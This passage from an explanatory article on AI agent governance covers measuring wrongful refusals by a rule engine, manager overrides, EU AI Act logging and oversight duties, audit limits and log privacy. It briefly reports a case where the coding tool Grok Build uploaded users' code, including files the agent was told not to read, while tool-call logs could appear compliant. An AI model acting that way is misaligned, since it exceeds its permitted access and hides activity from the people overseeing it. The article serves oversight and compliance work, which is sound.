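The first is how many refusals were wrong, which the retailer can estimate by having people review a sample. The estimate may depend on how the reviewers read the policy. In *NOMOS*, the compiled rules would have refused 109 calls in successful airline and retail runs. At least four of those refusals were mistakes, and another 48 were mistakes only if one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has announced. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be about 4% or 48%, depending on how the policy's owner interprets that "yes".

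Overrides are also worth counting. If managers approve nearly every refund that REFUND-07 stops, the €200 limit may be too low, or the managers may have stopped reading the requests. AWS warns that relying on people as the main control can lead to "approval fatigue". The time managers spend on each approval would help distinguish the two explanations.

The third measure is the number of tools without any rule or reviewed label, since a policy is most likely to have gaps around new tools. The retailer should also list rules that no real call has ever tested. *NOMOS* found no calls in the successful recordings for one of its 40 combinations of rule and tool, and reported that combination as unobserved instead of counting it as a pass.

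When the owner decides a rule is no longer needed, the retailer can move it back to log-only mode for a few weeks before deleting it. The log will then show any calls the rule would still have stopped. The retailer should keep the old version and the dates it applied, because an auditor may later ask about a refund from that period.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging and oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores people's credit. The retailer's support agent probably isn't one, but an agent that screened its job applicants would be, even if a person approved each decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) stresses that there is no exemption for systems with a human in the loop. The law firm Arthur Cox likewise explains that high-risk systems must have oversight, and that having it doesn't take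 them out of that category.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

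The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it in a safe state. A rule that forbids every tool call could form part of a stop button. But if it took effect halfway through a task, it might leave an applicant rejected in one database and invited to an interview in another, so the company would also need a way to finish or reverse the work.

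Deployers, as the Act calls organisations that use high-risk systems, also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

More detailed guidance has been slow to arrive. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission planned separate guidelines for 2026 on the requirements themselves and on the duties of providers and deployers, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

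### What an auditor can infer

Suppose an auditor has every version of REFUND-07 and a log of each decision, with the call, the facts the engine used and the rule version. The auditor can recalculate each decision and confirm that every logged refund over €200 had an approval. This shows that the engine applied the rule correctly to the calls it received, but not that it received every call.

The auditor can check whether any refunds bypassed the logged route by comparing the log with the payment system's own records. A refund that appears in the payment records but not in the log must have taken another route, unless the log is incomplete. Data can be harder to trace than money, because a copied file may leave no such record.

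*AI Agent Governance*, a post by Roy and Narang for Docker, which sells controls for agents, describes a case from July 2026. A researcher found that the coding tool Grok Build was uploading users' code in the background, including files the agent had been told not to read. A log of the agent's tool calls could have shown perfect compliance while those files left the computer. The developer later disabled the uploads.

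The log also can't show that the facts were true, that the policy was sensible or that anyone read a request before approving it. For human oversight, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends evidence of who reviews the system, what they may decide, what prompts them to step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An organisation chart alone doesn't provide this evidence. TechTarget argues that a policy engine can supply records for Article 12, but people have to decide whether a system is high-risk and carry out oversight.

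### The privacy of the logs

When the retailer's engine refuses a case note because it contains customer 4471's identity number, a log of the full call stores that number anyway. Staff who can't see the number in the case system might then find it in the log.

Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can require a different period in both cases. A company therefore can't rely on the six-month minimum to justify keeping every detail of every conversation for that long.

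The retailer could keep a short record of each decision, with the time, the rule's version, the verdict and a reference to the customer's account. It could record that the identity number pattern matched without storing the number itself. But an auditor can't recalculate a decision without the facts it was based on, and the engineers can't replay a rule on calls that weren't saved.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the short records for the full period and a small sample of complete runs for a few weeks, with access limited to a few people. Testing rules on customers' conversations is a different purpose from answering their questions, so the privacy officer would have to decide whether the GDPR allows it. Replacing names and addresses with invented ones would reduce the risk, provided that the replacements preserve the details the rules check. For example, if every address became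 `person@example.com`, the addresses in a replay would no longer distinguish customers from couriers.
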